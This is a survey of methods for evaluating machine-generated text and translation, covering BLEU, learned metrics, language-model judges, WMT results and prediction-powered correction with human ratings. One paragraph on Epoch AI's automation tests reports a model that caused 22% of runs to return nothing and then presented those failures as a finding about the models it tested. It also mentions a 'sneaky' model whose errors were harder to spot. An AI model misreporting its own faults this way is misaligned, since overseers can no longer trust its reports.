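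Later work also found misplaced trust in answers to questions. In *The Dangers of Trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred and trusted systems that repeated the user's own words, and warned that such systems can seem reliable even when their sources don't support their answers. Similarly, the wrong solutions from Kirchner and Chen's "sneaky" model became harder for people to spot.

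Making a text more readable can make it less useful if the content is wrong, because readers have less reason to check a fluent sentence than a garbled one. This matters more as models improve, because fluent writing used to be a fair sign of a competent translation but is now almost universal.

Rough text may still be good enough. In Belz and Gatt's experiments, a simple converter turned attributes into words to make the descriptions, and in the second experiment people still clicked on the right picture at least 92% of the time. "Which will to Miami, Florida" has no main verb, but a reader can understand where Orejuela's plane is going. Someone who only wants to know whether a foreign letter is a bill or an advertisement can use an even rougher translation. The same roughness would be unacceptable in a contract, where a missing verb can change who owes what. A developer can't tell from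 a readability score alone whether a text is good enough, because that depends on what the reader means to do with it.

### Top of the index, but short of the standard

Benchmark scores raise a similar problem for today's most capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a benchmark-based index of model capabilities. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that in November 2026 the index put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

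Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Epoch AI had run a similar test in October, with 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. At the time, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked lower, but both met 65% of the requirements.

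Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why 65% still counts as a failure. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it, and a person must find and fix each mistake before anyone can use the result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to make its point, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow. A specialist would notice both faults even if the prose were fluent, but a hurried reader might not.

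Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate usefulness because designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, despite its place on the index, and finds the model poor at working out what the user wants.

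This evidence is also limited because all the tasks come from one organisation, and there are so few that a couple of unusual results could move an average by several points. Grading against a list of requirements still depends on expert judgement, although the experts judge whether they would accept the work, which is close to an outcome. Epoch AI has gone beyond grading for one task. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the group removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

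### The cost of measuring outcomes

Many researchers object that outcome studies are too slow and too narrow for routine use. Belz and Gatt needed 4,500 trials to compare descriptions a few words long, while BLEU scores for the same systems take seconds to compute. If a hospital spent several months testing one model's notes, the developer might replace the model before the study ended. Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues reviewed ten years of work in *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems* and found very few published studies that measured how a text generator performed inside a complete system. They suggest cost as the reason. Each study also covers only one sort of text, reader and task.

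Reiter accepts much of this and does not ask academic researchers to run real-world trials of every system, but proposes that a few trials could show where BLEU is trustworthy. Researchers could then use BLEU with confidence in those settings, as medical researchers do with a surrogate endpoint that earlier trials have confirmed.

Much of the data may already exist. Companies that run online services often use A/B testing, in which they give different groups of real users different versions of a system and compare the results. Reiter suspects that providers of translation and similar services have done a great deal of this. They could measure editing time as well as satisfaction, and publish only how well the results correlate with BLEU. However, such results are commercially confidential, so companies have a reason not to publish them.

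The reply seems right, but the "few" trials would have to be fairly large. Even a correlation of 0.70, the lowest that Reiter counts as medium, is statistically significant only with nine or more systems, and most outcome studies compare two or three. The trials would also have to be repeated whenever the technology changed. BLEU's agreement with human rankings of English-to-German systems changed greatly from one year to the next, so a trial on one generation of systems is weak evidence about the next. Code doesn't need such trials for correctness, because running the tests takes little more effort than computing BLEU.

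## Do learned metrics and language-model judges do better?

Prose can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so researchers have tried to build better scorers. Most of the newer ones use neural networks trained on large amounts of text, so they can treat "taken" and "led" as close in meaning. Until 2024 they usually agreed with human raters better than BLEU did. But many did worse than BLEU on the harder texts of WMT25, and all still miss faults that readers notice.

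### Matching word vectors

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, compares the output with a reference, as BLEU does, but it accepts partial matches. A pretrained language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on its neighbours. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. BERTScore pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the results. For output words o₁ … oₘ and reference words r₁ … rₙ,

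P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(oⱼ, rᵢ),

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(oⱼ, rᵢ),

and the final score is usually their F1.

If the reference is "he was led away" and the output is "he was taken away", no trigram matches, so BLEU without smoothing is 0. With invented similarities of 0.95 for each of the three shared words and 0.80 between "taken" and "led", precision and recall are both 3.65/4, or 0.91.

BERTScore is only weakly sensitive to grammar and word order. It can match any output word with any reference word, so scrambling a sentence lowers the score only as much as the new neighbours change the word vectors. It also penalises repetition less than BLEU does, because it has no clipping. In "the council approved the new bridge the new bridge", the second "bridge" can match the same reference word as the first, so precision stays high. Opposites such as "calm" and "nervous" can also have similar vectors,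 because they occur in similar sentences.

YiSi-1, a related metric that Lo presented in 2019, gives rarer words more weight, so "Miami" counts for more than "the", unlike in BLEU.

### Networks trained on human ratings

BERTScore uses no human ratings. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are networks that their developers fitted to such ratings.

BLEURT, which Sellam and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, is a neural network that reads the output and the reference together and produces one score. Human ratings are scarce, so the developers first trained it on millions of Wikipedia sentences that a program had altered, for example by dropping words. The network learned to predict how BLEU, BERTScore and other automatic metrics would score each altered sentence. The developers then trained it on human ratings from WMT.

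COMET, from Rei and colleagues in the same year, also reads the source text. A multilingual network turns the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. The metric multiplies and subtracts these vectors to show where they differ, and a smaller network converts the result into a score. Training reduces the average squared gap between that score and the human one:

loss = (1/N) Σ (score − rating)².

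The widely used metric COMET-22 was trained on scores that raters gave translations at WMT between 2017 and 2019, and on one other set of rated translations.

MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on standardised 0–100 scores, then on a mixture of those scores and MQM penalties (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). Because the two scales mean different things, each training example has a label naming its scale.

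Such a network can learn, without an explicit rule, to mark down bad grammar or a repeated phrase if raters did so and the rated texts contained enough examples. Most of these metrics give a single number, so a developer cannot tell from a low score whether the grammar or the meaning was wrong. xCOMET, a later version of COMET, helps by marking the words it treats as errors.

### Scoring without a reference

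Kim, Park and Kim (2026) point out in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* that different faults require different evidence. A reader can check grammar from the translation alone, but needs the whole translated document to check that a person's name stays the same throughout. To check the meaning, the reader needs the source as well.

GRUEN, a 2020 metric by Zhu and Bhat, scores the output without comparing it to a reference. For grammar, it combines a language model's probabilities with a classifier trained on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It then subtracts points when two sentences share too much of their wording, when neighbouring sentences are barely related, or when the sentences seem to be in the wrong order. It cannot tell whether a text is true, so an old match report with the team names changed would score as well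 as an accurate one.

Quality estimation metrics score a translation against its source instead of a reference. CometKiwi, one such metric, is otherwise built much like BLEURT. It could in principle catch both the missing verb and the missing name in "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..."

UvA-MT, an entry at WMT25, instead scored each translation by the average probability that a language model gave to its words. Among the 11 main entries that scored every language, it agreed least with human raters on the quality of whole systems. Probability is also a doubtful guide to quality because language models give very high probability to text that repeats itself.

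### Asking a language model to judge

GEMBA (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) prompts a general language model, without training it further, to compare a translation with its source and score it from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). A second version, GEMBA-MQM, prompts the model to mark errors as a human MQM rater would, and a program turns them into a score. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so GEMBA V2 runs the model ten times on each segment and combines the results.

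A judge of this kind can detect bad grammar, repetition and contradictions if its prompt includes the text where they occur and asks about them. FACET, which Kim and colleagues entered at WMT26, gives one model three separate prompts. The fluency prompt shows only the translated segment, the accuracy prompt adds the source, and the consistency prompt shows the whole translated document. The model rates each error from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the sum, so errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give −6.

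The consistency prompt changed the scores of 10.1% of the items but hardly affected the ranking of systems, partly because consistency errors are rare. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, also had trouble tracking recurring names and terms across a long document.

### The WMT tests

In WMT's 2022 evaluation, learned metrics agreed with human judgements better than overlap metrics did, and CometKiwi won the contest for scoring translations without a reference. A combination of xCOMET models won in 2023. Metrics trained on human ratings did well again in 2024, even on translations by large language models, though that round covered only three language pairs.

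The WMT25 results did not follow this pattern. WMT25 covered 16 language pairs and used that year's deliberately difficult texts, in segments as long as paragraphs. The table gives averages from Lavie and colleagues over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system column shows soft pairwise accuracy. The segment column shows how often a metric ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the raters, counting a tie as correct when the raters also tied.

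| Metric | Kind | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Judge using OpenAI's o3, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA V2 | Judge, ten answers combined | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap of letters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 0.770 | 0.553 |
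| BLEU | Overlap of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained on ratings, sees only the output | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Trained on ratings, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The language-model judges were best at ranking whole systems, but the top three metrics on single segments were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which is trained on human ratings. BLEU also beat MetricX-25 and COMET-22 at both levels. The two Sentinel metrics are deliberately limited as a check on the test, and CometKiwi did worse than the Sentinel metric that isn't given the source.

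Scores in the segment column depend partly on how finely a metric grades. Sentinel-src is not given the translations, so it always predicts a tie, and its score of 0.193 suggests that raters tied about 19% of the pairs. A random ordering would then get about half of the remaining pairs right, or about 40% of all pairs. Claude 4 scored below that, probably because a judge often gives several translations the same round number, and each such tie counts as a miss if the raters had a preference. GEMBA V2 combines ten answers from a smaller model and scored 0.533, which fits this explanation, although its prompt also differed.

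The organisers could not fully explain why the simple metrics did so well. They mention difficult sources, long segments, the small number of segments and the wide range of languages as possible reasons. Going back to plain pairwise accuracy barely changed the system results.

Some of this is because translation systems are tuned to learned metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU stayed at 0.77 and GPT-4.1 fell to 0.840. COMET-22 therefore matched BLEU but didn't beat it.

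Reference quality also mattered. In some language pairs, raters had ranked the human reference above every machine translation, and in others they had ranked it about tenth. On the pairs with weak references, YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore lost about 0.15 in system accuracy, while several judges that use no reference gained 0.1 to 0.2. The advantage of the simple metrics therefore depends on good references, which many developers do not have.

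Developers also need to know how large a lead must be before human raters are likely to agree with it. For an 80% chance that raters would also find a significant difference, the lead had to be 3.0 points on BLEU, 0.017 on COMET-22 and 6.1 points out of 100 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

For WMT26, WMT (2026) planned to use machine translations that people had corrected, or translations that a program had selected, as references instead of translations done from scratch. That may favour overlap metrics, because such references look more like machine output. The planned comparison set ran from BLEU and BERTScore to recent general models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4. The conference programme on Machine Translate gives the findings the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That would be a marked change from 2025, when small open judges trailed badly, with system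 accuracies of 0.667 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.527 for Mistral-7B.

### Broken translations

Some WMT25 systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they used the cut-off that worked best on the same data, which favours the metrics. The figures are F1 scores as percentages.

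| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| BLEU | 80 | 39 | 18 | 35 | 9 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

The Arabic scores make the metrics look better than they are. Sentinel-src isn't given the translations, yet it reached an F1 of 76%, probably because so many of the Arabic translations were bad that flagging all of them gives a high score. Claude 4 scored barely higher. In the three languages where the main problem was the wrong language, dialect or script, the second rater scored far higher than every metric. The two judges beat the second rater in Icelandic and Russian, but in those languages even the two human raters seldom agreed on which translations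 were that bad.

### Languages with little training text

BERTScore and COMET can only be as good as the network that produces their vectors. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested this on two West African languages in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*. XLM-RoBERTa, the network behind both metrics, was trained on some Hausa text but no Fongbe. Three people per language rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, while the automatic scores came from 2,500 sentences.

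| Language | System | Human rating | BERTScore | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.20 | 0.880 | 0.356 | 7.18 |
| Fongbe | GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 0.860 | 0.375 | 1.87 |
| Fongbe | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 0.884 | 0.365 | 4.97 |
| Hausa | GPT-4o mini | 4.46 | 0.876 | 0.587 | 14.19 |
| Hausa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 0.878 | 0.597 | 15.75 |
| Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 0.877 | 0.584 | 13.51 |

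For Fongbe, Gemini won 99% of the raters' votes for best system, but BERTScore ranked Claude slightly ahead of it and COMET ranked Gemini last. COMET's highest Fongbe score, 0.432, went to Qwen2.5-7B, which scored so low on BLEU that Adjovi and colleagues left it out of the human evaluation. BLEU ranked Gemini first, as the raters did, but reversed the order of the other two systems. For Hausa, the raters' scores for GPT-4o mini and Gemini differed by more than a point, while their BERTScores differed by 0.001. Every metric ranked Claude first for Hausa, although raters preferred GPT-4o mini.

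The researchers think this happens because the network gives nearly the same vector to every text in these languages. Pairs of different Fongbe texts had an average similarity of 0.996, and pairs of different Hausa texts 0.995, while they would expect 0.5 to 0.7 from a network that separates meanings. A bad translation therefore matches the reference almost as well as a good one. The researchers did not make the same measurement for a well-resourced language, so the figures don't show that the problem is specific to Hausa and Fongbe.

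The human ratings have limits too. The Fongbe raters scored their own reading ability at 3 out of 5, because few people learn to read the language at school. The references were also poor, and one "Fongbe" reference was in Chinese. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 2.20 and about 1.0 with near-unanimous votes.

### Whole documents

A translation can be good sentence by sentence but bad as a document, for instance if a character's name or the level of politeness keeps changing. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluation scores reflect this. They took English-to-Korean translations from WMT25 and made mixed documents in which successive segments came from different systems. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ESA ratings to coherent documents, mixed documents and isolated segments.

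The coherent documents averaged 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9. Raters marked 2.31 errors per segment in the coherent documents and 2.37 in the mixed ones. Fourteen automatic metrics, including xCOMET, MetricX and GEMBA V2, also gave the two kinds equivalent scores, and the rankings of systems did not change.

This result was inevitable for the metrics that score each segment separately, because they receive the same segments whichever document those segments sit in. The failures of metrics that take the whole document as input are more informative. Kim and colleagues counted scores as equivalent when they differed by less than a margin fixed beforehand, which was 3 points out of 100 for the human ratings. That margin is wider than the gap between some neighbouring systems, but the human scores were slightly higher for the mixed documents, so a stricter margin would not have revealed any penalty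 for incoherence.

Readers could see the difference when asked about it. When three raters had to say which of two versions of a passage read as if one person had translated all of it, they picked the coherent version 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore blame the rating method, which scores each segment and has no place to record faults between segments. The study covers one language pair and one kind of incoherence. It kept the sentences in order, so it doesn't show whether the metrics would detect jumbled ones.

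### Catchphrases and jokes

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studies a few lines that matter far more than their length suggests. These are 71 quotations from five Soviet comedies, which Russian speakers chose in an online poll and still use as jokes. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the full subtitles under six conditions, ranging from no help to a list of the quotations with approved translations. The first author rated the translated quotations without knowing which condition had produced each one. The table shows how well each scorer's ranking of the six conditions matched this human ranking, as an average Spearman correlation over the five films.

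| Scorer | GPT-6 Sol | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, whole film | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| xCOMET, whole film | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| MetricX, whole film | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole film | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| MetricX, quotations only | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, quotations with human-approved notes | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Averaging over a whole film hides the problem, because only a few dozen of its thousands of subtitles carry the jokes. But the learned metrics did no better when they scored only the quotations, because they gave higher scores to translations that stayed close to the Russian. In one film, a kindergarten director introduces himself as the wolf in a rhymed couplet. Without help, the models nearly always translated the couplet as accurate but unrhymed prose, which lost the joke.

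The same model that failed as a judge of whole films did well when its prompt included a short explanation of why each line was funny and a translation that a person had approved. Part of this success was easy to achieve, because one of the six conditions supplied the approved translations themselves. Without that condition, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.52. The notes could also mislead the judge. On one film, for an older translator, the human rater ranked the translations written with the notes last, but the judge ranked them second, behind only the approved ones.

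The language-model judges also missed different errors. GPT-5-mini never penalized a lost rhyme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it seldom detected when a translation lost an allusion to five-star Soviet cognac. All the human ratings came from one person, who had also approved the notes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### How judges compare with people, and where they are biased

The best-known evidence that language-model judges can match people comes from a 2023 study of chatbot answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers that experts had also compared. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 therefore followed the majority preference about as well as another rater would, though that preference may have been wrong.

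The same experiments found that GPT-4 and an early version of Claude both tended to favour whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude in only 24%. A common remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a preference only if the two verdicts agree. A judge that scores one text at a time, as GEMBA does, avoids this bias.

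To test for a bias towards length, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained numbered lists and added reworded copies of the same items. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, but the two weaker judges did so in 91%. A judge can therefore fail to penalise repetition, as ROUGE recall does. These judges are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show that the size of a bias varies greatly between models.

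Judges may also favour their own output or text like it. In the film study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5-mini both scored Opus 5.5's unaided translations above GPT-6 Sol's on all five films, while the human rater did so on only one. Favouring related models cannot alone explain this, because GPT-5-mini belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Sol. Zamaraeva and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing the same translator under different conditions, since such a bias would affect every condition alike.

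FACET's results at WMT26 hint that it favours machine-like text more broadly. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many machine systems. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or FACET may have marked down the freer choices of people working without a machine draft. FACET's developers leave the question to WMT's human ratings.

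### What learned metrics inherit from their ratings

A network trained on human ratings learns to predict those ratings, including the raters' mistakes. COMET-22's training data included scores from crowd workers, whom Freitag and colleagues found much worse than professionals at telling human translations from machine ones.

Such a network also learns which languages usually get low scores. Translations into languages with little training text have mostly been poor, so a metric can give a good translation a low score because of its language. Lavie and colleagues warn of this bias and of unreliable scores on types of text that the training ratings did not cover.

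A metric trained on human ratings cannot learn to detect a fault that the rating method doesn't record. The translation ratings collected over decades are scores for single segments, and Kim and colleagues argue that more training on them cannot teach a metric to assess a whole document. That would require new ratings in which people answer questions about the document as a whole.

Newer ratings are more plentiful but not always more informative. The WMT26 evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Each error is labelled major or minor, in nearly equal numbers, but none has a category. A metric trained on those marks could learn how serious an error is, but not whether it made the text hard to read or changed its meaning.

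## How can a few human ratings correct an automatic score?

Learned metrics and language-model judges can score every text a system writes, but their biases vary with the language, the system and the kind of text. Human raters give the judgement a developer wants, but they can read only a small sample. Prediction-powered evaluation combines the two by using a few human ratings to measure the error in the automatic scores.

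### Few accurate ratings or many biased scores

Suppose a developer wants to know how much higher people rate system A than system B on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If people rate both systems' versions of 200 texts, the average difference has a standard error of 20/√200, or about 1.4 points.

A metric can score far more texts, but it may overstate A's lead by, say, 3 points on average. Scoring 100,000 texts would remove the random variation but not this 3-point error. Human ratings of only 44 texts have a standard error of the same size (20/√44 = 3.0), so even an unlimited number of these automatic scores would estimate A's lead about as accurately as 44 human ratings. The developer can't detect the error from the automatic scores alone, because a confidence interval calculated from them covers only random variation.

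### How the correction works

The developer scores every text with the metric and picks some texts at random for people to rate. For each text, let d be A's lead according to the raters and f its lead according to the metric. In its simplest form, the method takes the metric's average lead on the unrated texts and adds the average gap between d and f on the rated ones. A weight, λ, controls how much the metric counts:

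estimate = λ × f̄ᵤ + (d̄ᵣ − λ × f̄ᵣ).

Here f̄ᵤ is the metric's average lead on the unrated texts, while f̄ᵣ and d̄ᵣ are the metric's and the raters' average leads on the rated texts. If λ is 0, the formula gives the plain human average. Rearranging it shows what the metric contributes:

estimate = d̄ᵣ + λ × (f̄ᵤ − f̄ᵣ).

The metric only adjusts the human average for chance in which texts were rated. If it gives A a bigger lead on the unrated texts than on the rated ones, the raters probably saw texts that suited A less well than usual, so the estimate of A's lead goes up.

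For any fixed λ, a bad metric does not bias the estimate. The rated texts are a random sample, so f̄ᵤ and f̄ᵣ have the same expected value, however wrong that value is. The two terms cancel on average and leave the expected value of d̄ᵣ, which is the true human lead. A metric that gave A ten extra points on every text would raise both averages by ten and leave the estimate unchanged. In practice the developer estimates λ from the ratings, which adds a small bias that shrinks faster than the random error as the ratings accumulate.

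The best λ is the one that makes the estimate least variable. Let L be the number of rated texts, U the number of unrated ones, s_d and s_f the standard deviations of d and f, and ρ the correlation between d and f. Then

best λ = ρ × s_d ÷ [s_f × (1 + L/U)],

and with that weight

variance = (s_d² ÷ L) × [1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)].

The first factor is the variance of the human average without the metric, so the bracket shows how much the metric reduces that variance. Dividing L by the bracket gives the number of human ratings needed for the same precision without the metric.

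### A worked example

With 200 rated texts, 800 unrated ones and a correlation of 0.6 between the automatic scores and the human ratings, the bracket is 1 − 0.36 × 0.8, or 0.712. The 200 ratings then give the same precision as about 281 ratings used alone (200/0.712). With unlimited unrated text, the bracket falls to 0.64 and the equivalent number rises to about 312, the most that extra automatic scores can achieve at this correlation.

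Now suppose s_d is 20 and s_f is 10, so the best λ is 0.96. The raters give A a lead of 2.0 on the rated texts. The metric gives A a lead of 5.0 on the same texts and 6.0 on the rest. The estimated lead is 2.0 + 0.96 × (6.0 − 5.0), or about 3.0.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of 200 texts | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Metric scores of 1,000 texts | 5.8 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
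| Corrected estimate | 3.0 | 0.6 to 5.3 |

The metric's interval is the narrowest and does not overlap the one from the human ratings. The corrected interval is about 16% narrower than the human one. It also excludes zero, but mainly because the estimate happened to move up in this example, when it could as easily have moved down.

### Tests on translation data

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024. Each set had 11 to 17 translation systems and 1,098 to 1,955 texts with human scores for every system. They treated the average human score over the full set as the true value. Then they drew 20 to 200 texts whose ratings the method could use and 800 whose ratings they hid, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

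A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of such trials. Intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores, which rate translations from 0 to 100, contained it about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those calculated from the human ratings alone.

MetricX had the same problem on the Czech-to-Ukrainian data. Gao and colleagues compared tests that used MetricX scores for 880 texts with tests that used only 80 human ratings. For some pairs of systems, the tests with 880 scores were less likely to detect the real difference. Adding MetricX scores to the human ratings consistently made the tests more likely to detect it. Correcting BLEU scores in the same way also gave intervals with close to the right coverage, but they were only slightly narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

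### The saving ratio

When there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, the share of ratings that a metric saves is ρ². Gao and colleagues calculate this share for every pair of systems in a data set and call the average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that an evaluator needs about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. To check the ratio, they counted how many ratings each metric saved in reaching an 80% chance of detecting each real difference. The correlation between those counts and the ratio was between 0.86 and 0.99 in the six data sets.

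| Data set | Best metric | Its saving ratio | BLEU's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 | 0.013 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.003 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 0.124 | 0.043 |

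These savings are much smaller than in the worked example. The best ratio, 0.186, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, and the average correlation over all metrics and pairs was between 0.17 and 0.25. With the best metric, 200 ratings would be equivalent to between about 220 and 246, and with BLEU to at most 209.

The ratio uses the squared correlation, which has no sign, so it does not measure agreement. A metric that reliably gave the worse text the higher score, with a correlation of −0.6, would save as much as one with a correlation of 0.6, but its best λ would be negative. A metric is useless here when it has no relation to the ratings. Real metrics with a negative correlation tend to be nearly useless too. In the English-to-German data, a metric called REUSE ranked whole systems roughly backwards (r = −0.65), but its saving ratio was only 0.008.

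A metric that ranks systems well also doesn't necessarily save many human ratings. On the English-to-German data, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy of the 31 metrics but came tenth for savings, while the MetricX version that saved the most came sixth for accuracy. Ranking two systems depends on the metric's average score difference between them being right, and the correction cancels any error in that average. Savings depend on how closely the metric's score differences follow the changes in system A's lead from text to text.

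Evaluators can often save more ratings by having people rate both systems on the same texts than by using an automatic metric. Gao and colleagues calculated that if raters saw different texts for each system, the variance of the human-only estimate would rise by an average of 16% for English to Chinese and 181% for English to Russian. By that measure, using the same texts saved more ratings than the best metric did in five of the six data sets.

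### When the ratings are noisy

The savings are this small partly because raters disagree with one another, and no metric can predict the random part of a rating. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) showed this in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, before the term "prediction-powered" existed. Their estimator is nearly the same, but it corrects one system's average score rather than a difference. They proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, so a better formula cannot make up for a weak metric without further assumptions.

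Let γ be the variance due to raters' disagreement divided by the variance in quality between texts. Let ρ now be the metric's correlation with the average of infinitely many raters. Then the number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) ÷ (1 − ρ² + γ).

With no noise, γ is 0 and a correlation of 0.71 halves the number of ratings needed. With noise, even a perfect metric saves only a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the ratings. Chaganty and colleagues measured γ for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

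| What people judged | Noise ratio γ | Most a perfect metric could save |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.23 | 45% |
| Overall quality | 1.00 | 50% |
| Absence of redundancy | 0.61 | 62% |
| Amount of editing needed | 0.36 | 74% |

Raters disagreed most about fluency, so a metric can save least on the judgement closest to readability.

Using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity, Chaganty and colleagues saved 7% to 13% of the ratings across the summaries and a set of answers to search questions, far below these limits. One reason is that 56% of the 1,455 distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L. The metrics are now old, but the best saving ratios on the WMT data, 9% to 19%, are not much better.

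Raters charged about $0.40 to edit a summary and $0.15 to score its overall quality, but the amount of editing was a less noisy measure. If the variance between texts is set to 1, noise adds 1.00 to the variance of a quality score and 0.36 to that of an edit. Editing therefore needs about a third fewer summaries, at nearly three times the price for each. With a perfect metric, only the noise would remain, and the two methods would cost about the same. Editing is therefore worth paying for mainly when the developer wants to know the editing time, as with the doctors' notes.

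The correction also inherits any fault the raters share, as learned metrics do. If the ratings come from crowd workers, the corrected score is an unbiased estimate of what crowd workers think.

### A ceiling for judges

A stronger judge should save more human labels, but the strongest available judge is often no more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that correcting the verdicts of such a judge cannot reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

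Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of answers correctly. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge fails 90 of them. It also fails 90 of the 900 right answers, so half of the answers it fails are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.39, so using the judge can save at most 39% of the human labels. If the model and the judge improve at the same rate, this limit rises towards 50% but never reaches it.

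Dorner and colleagues found savings in their experiments that were "even more modest" than the limit. The theorem covers answers that are right or wrong, so it does not apply directly to readability scores. It does suggest that better judges won't remove the need for human ratings as long as the models they grade improve too.

### Small samples

The usual significance test can find false differences too often when there are few human ratings. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with no real difference, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of trials. With 20 rated texts and 800 unrated ones, the standard corrected test found one in 7% to 12% of trials. The rate was highest for data with many extreme scores, but it reached 10% even with well-behaved data.

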